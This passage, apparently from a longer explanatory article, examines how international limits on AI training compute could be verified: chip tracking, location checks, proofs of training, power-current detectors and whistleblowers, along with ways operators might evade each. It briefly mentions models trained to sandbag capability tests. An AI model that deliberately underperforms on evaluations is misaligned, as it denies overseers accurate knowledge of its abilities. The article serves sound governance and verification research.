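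A company could also spread its training across sites. If five data centers each do a fifth of a run, an auditor at one of them sees only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, so someone has to add up the operations from all five. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the lack of a combined total as the main weakness of cloud billing records, which cover only one provider's customers and omit the chips that companies own.

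The most serious gap is that a limit on training operations doesn't cover the computing used to run a trained model. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, or if many copies work on the same problem and compare their answers. A developer could stay under the limit while running a million copies of its best model as researchers, the kind of acceleration that worries Amodei most. The chip logs would show that the machines were busy, but the auditor would have to find out whether they were serving customers or designing the next model.

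Reinforcement learning makes this distinction even harder to draw, because the model generates much of the text it learns from. The rule of thumb leaves out the operations that generate this text, which look a lot like ordinary use.

### Why not limit capability directly?

A limit on capability addresses what people worry about more directly than a limit on computing, but it gives a company a reason to want low scores. The company can test its model half-heartedly or train it to sandbag (deliberately underperform), which auditors can't yet detect reliably. A limit on computing avoids this problem because a chip's running time doesn't depend on how hard the tester tries to get a high result.

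A company may not discover that a model exceeds the limit until it has already trained it, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before then. Better tools can also make the model more capable later, without any new training for an auditor to notice. Rivals would also have to agree on the test, and each could try to write it in its own favor.

An agreement could therefore limit something easier to measure:

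| Limit | What an outsider would check | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train one model | Chip logs and the declared training run | Use better algorithms |
| Total computing power used for research | Logs that separate research from serving customers | Record research as customer service |
| Waiting period before a new model assists research | The date training ended, and who used the model afterward | Use an unfinished version before training officially ends |
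| Minimum time between major training runs | Start dates and chip logs | Make each run larger |

A combination would be harder to evade than any one of these. A cap on research computing, for example, would limit how much a company could gain by running thousands of copies of a small, efficient model as AI researchers. Capability tests would still be useful as a warning. If a model did much better than its declared computing power would predict, the parties would know that either the declaration was false or the limit was out of date.

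### Checking a rival state

Governments are harder to check than companies because they can order people to lie, forge records and keep inspectors out. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, that known data centers have no undeclared uses, and that nobody has a hidden data center. They propose six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The layers are largely independent, so a state would have to defeat all of them at once to cheat. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

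Finding a hidden data center is difficult, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead. Inspectors can visit a site and compare serial numbers with the records, as American export officials already do. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro defeated this check. In the alleged scheme, dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers filled a site after the real ones had gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore test whether the machines work, and could also demand at short notice that a company send back a few randomly chosen chips.

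A cheaper check uses signal travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and think it could be ready in about a year, but regulators do not yet use it for export controls. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. It is one of three chip bills that Amodei supports.

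### Records from chips and proofs of training

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which applied earlier research on proving that someone had really trained a model to the problem of enforcing rules on AI. It works roughly like this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory.
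2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights from various stages.
3. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and asks the developer to show which declared run each one came from.
4. The inspector reruns a few short stretches of the training, to confirm that the stated data and code really turn one saved copy of the weights into the next.

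The inspector doesn't have to repeat the whole run or read every chip. As with the inventory, a random sample of 300 chips would probably catch a hidden project that occupies 1 percent of them throughout. A developer could try to fake a transcript afterward, but it would have to find data and code that produce the same weights.

Researchers have tested parts of this method on small models, but nobody has used it on a frontier training run. Reruns don't match perfectly because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. The inspector therefore has to allow a margin of error, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues also want better tests to detect data and code designed to fool an inspector who reruns only part of the training. The two states would need a computer they both trust, on which an inspector could run one side's secret code without copying it.

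Both sides would also have to trust the chips. Many chips can already sign statements about the software they run, as in the secure enclave trial with Google's model, but Google took part willingly. A Chinese official would have to trust signatures from a chip designed in the United States, and an American official would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that tracking through chip software would not stop a determined state, though it could help against smaller groups.

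### Listening to a chip's power supply

Sensors outside the chip avoid some of this distrust, because the inspector can bring them. The most detailed recent test is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which used a probe clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia chip to record the current for 23.4 hours. The operator in the experiment had declared that the chip would only answer users' requests or sit idle. Kimpson fitted a detector to the current from these permitted activities alone, then tried to hide training from it in five ways, such as alternating training with permitted work.

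The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. By comparison, Kimpson cites two 2026 studies whose detectors were developed using examples of forbidden work. Both were at least 97 percent accurate in ordinary conditions, but one caught only 43 percent of training when it was disguised in a way those examples didn't include.

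A dishonest operator could sabotage Kimpson's method while the inspector records the permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm level made the detector miss one of the hidden runs completely and give no sign that anything was wrong. The inspector would need to supervise those recordings closely.

The experiment used one chip and a tiny model, did not include reinforcement learning, and did not test the detector against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat it. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together. This makes sense for large training runs, which need many chips, but inspectors would miss smaller runs.

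These tests are still more advanced than the work on intercepting data between chips. Baker and colleagues say that engineers have yet to design suitable devices for interception or identify existing ones that would work. Methods that work against human cheats may also not work for long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI.

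### Whistleblowers

People who work on a forbidden project can report it without any new technology, and they may know things that no sensor can measure, such as why a manager relabeled a training run as customer service. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs among the methods closest to ready, but say that how well these programs work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

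The chance that an insider reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 18 percent. AI could make insider reporting a weaker check over time, since a state that can give most of the work to AI agents needs to involve fewer people.

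Fear of punishment makes insiders less likely to report violations. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers, but someone who exposes a secret government project may face prison, and their country's own laws cannot protect them from its government. A treaty could require regular private interviews with randomly chosen staff, so that nobody draws attention by asking to speak to an inspector. It could also offer informants and their families a safe place to live abroad.

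Inspectors need insiders who are willing to speak out and can give specific information. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, as Nolan reports. His warning was serious and came from inside experience, but a reporting program would also need to learn which rule was broken, at which computing cluster, and when.

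### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify it. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two countries also have an official dialogue on AI, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. As of early December 2026, neither government has announced a shared limit on AI development.

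China's dismissal of Amodei's proposal may not be final. Singer attributes it to geopolitics and thinks Beijing could change its mind if Chinese companies start seeing dangerous behavior in their own models. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Better verification can't resolve a dispute over who stays ahead, because a country may reject a limit it considers unfair even if it is sure everyone would comply.

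The hotline is a modest start that doesn't require either side to reveal its chips or models. But it depends on each country to report its own incidents, so a lack of reports would be no more reassuring than a company's empty incident log.
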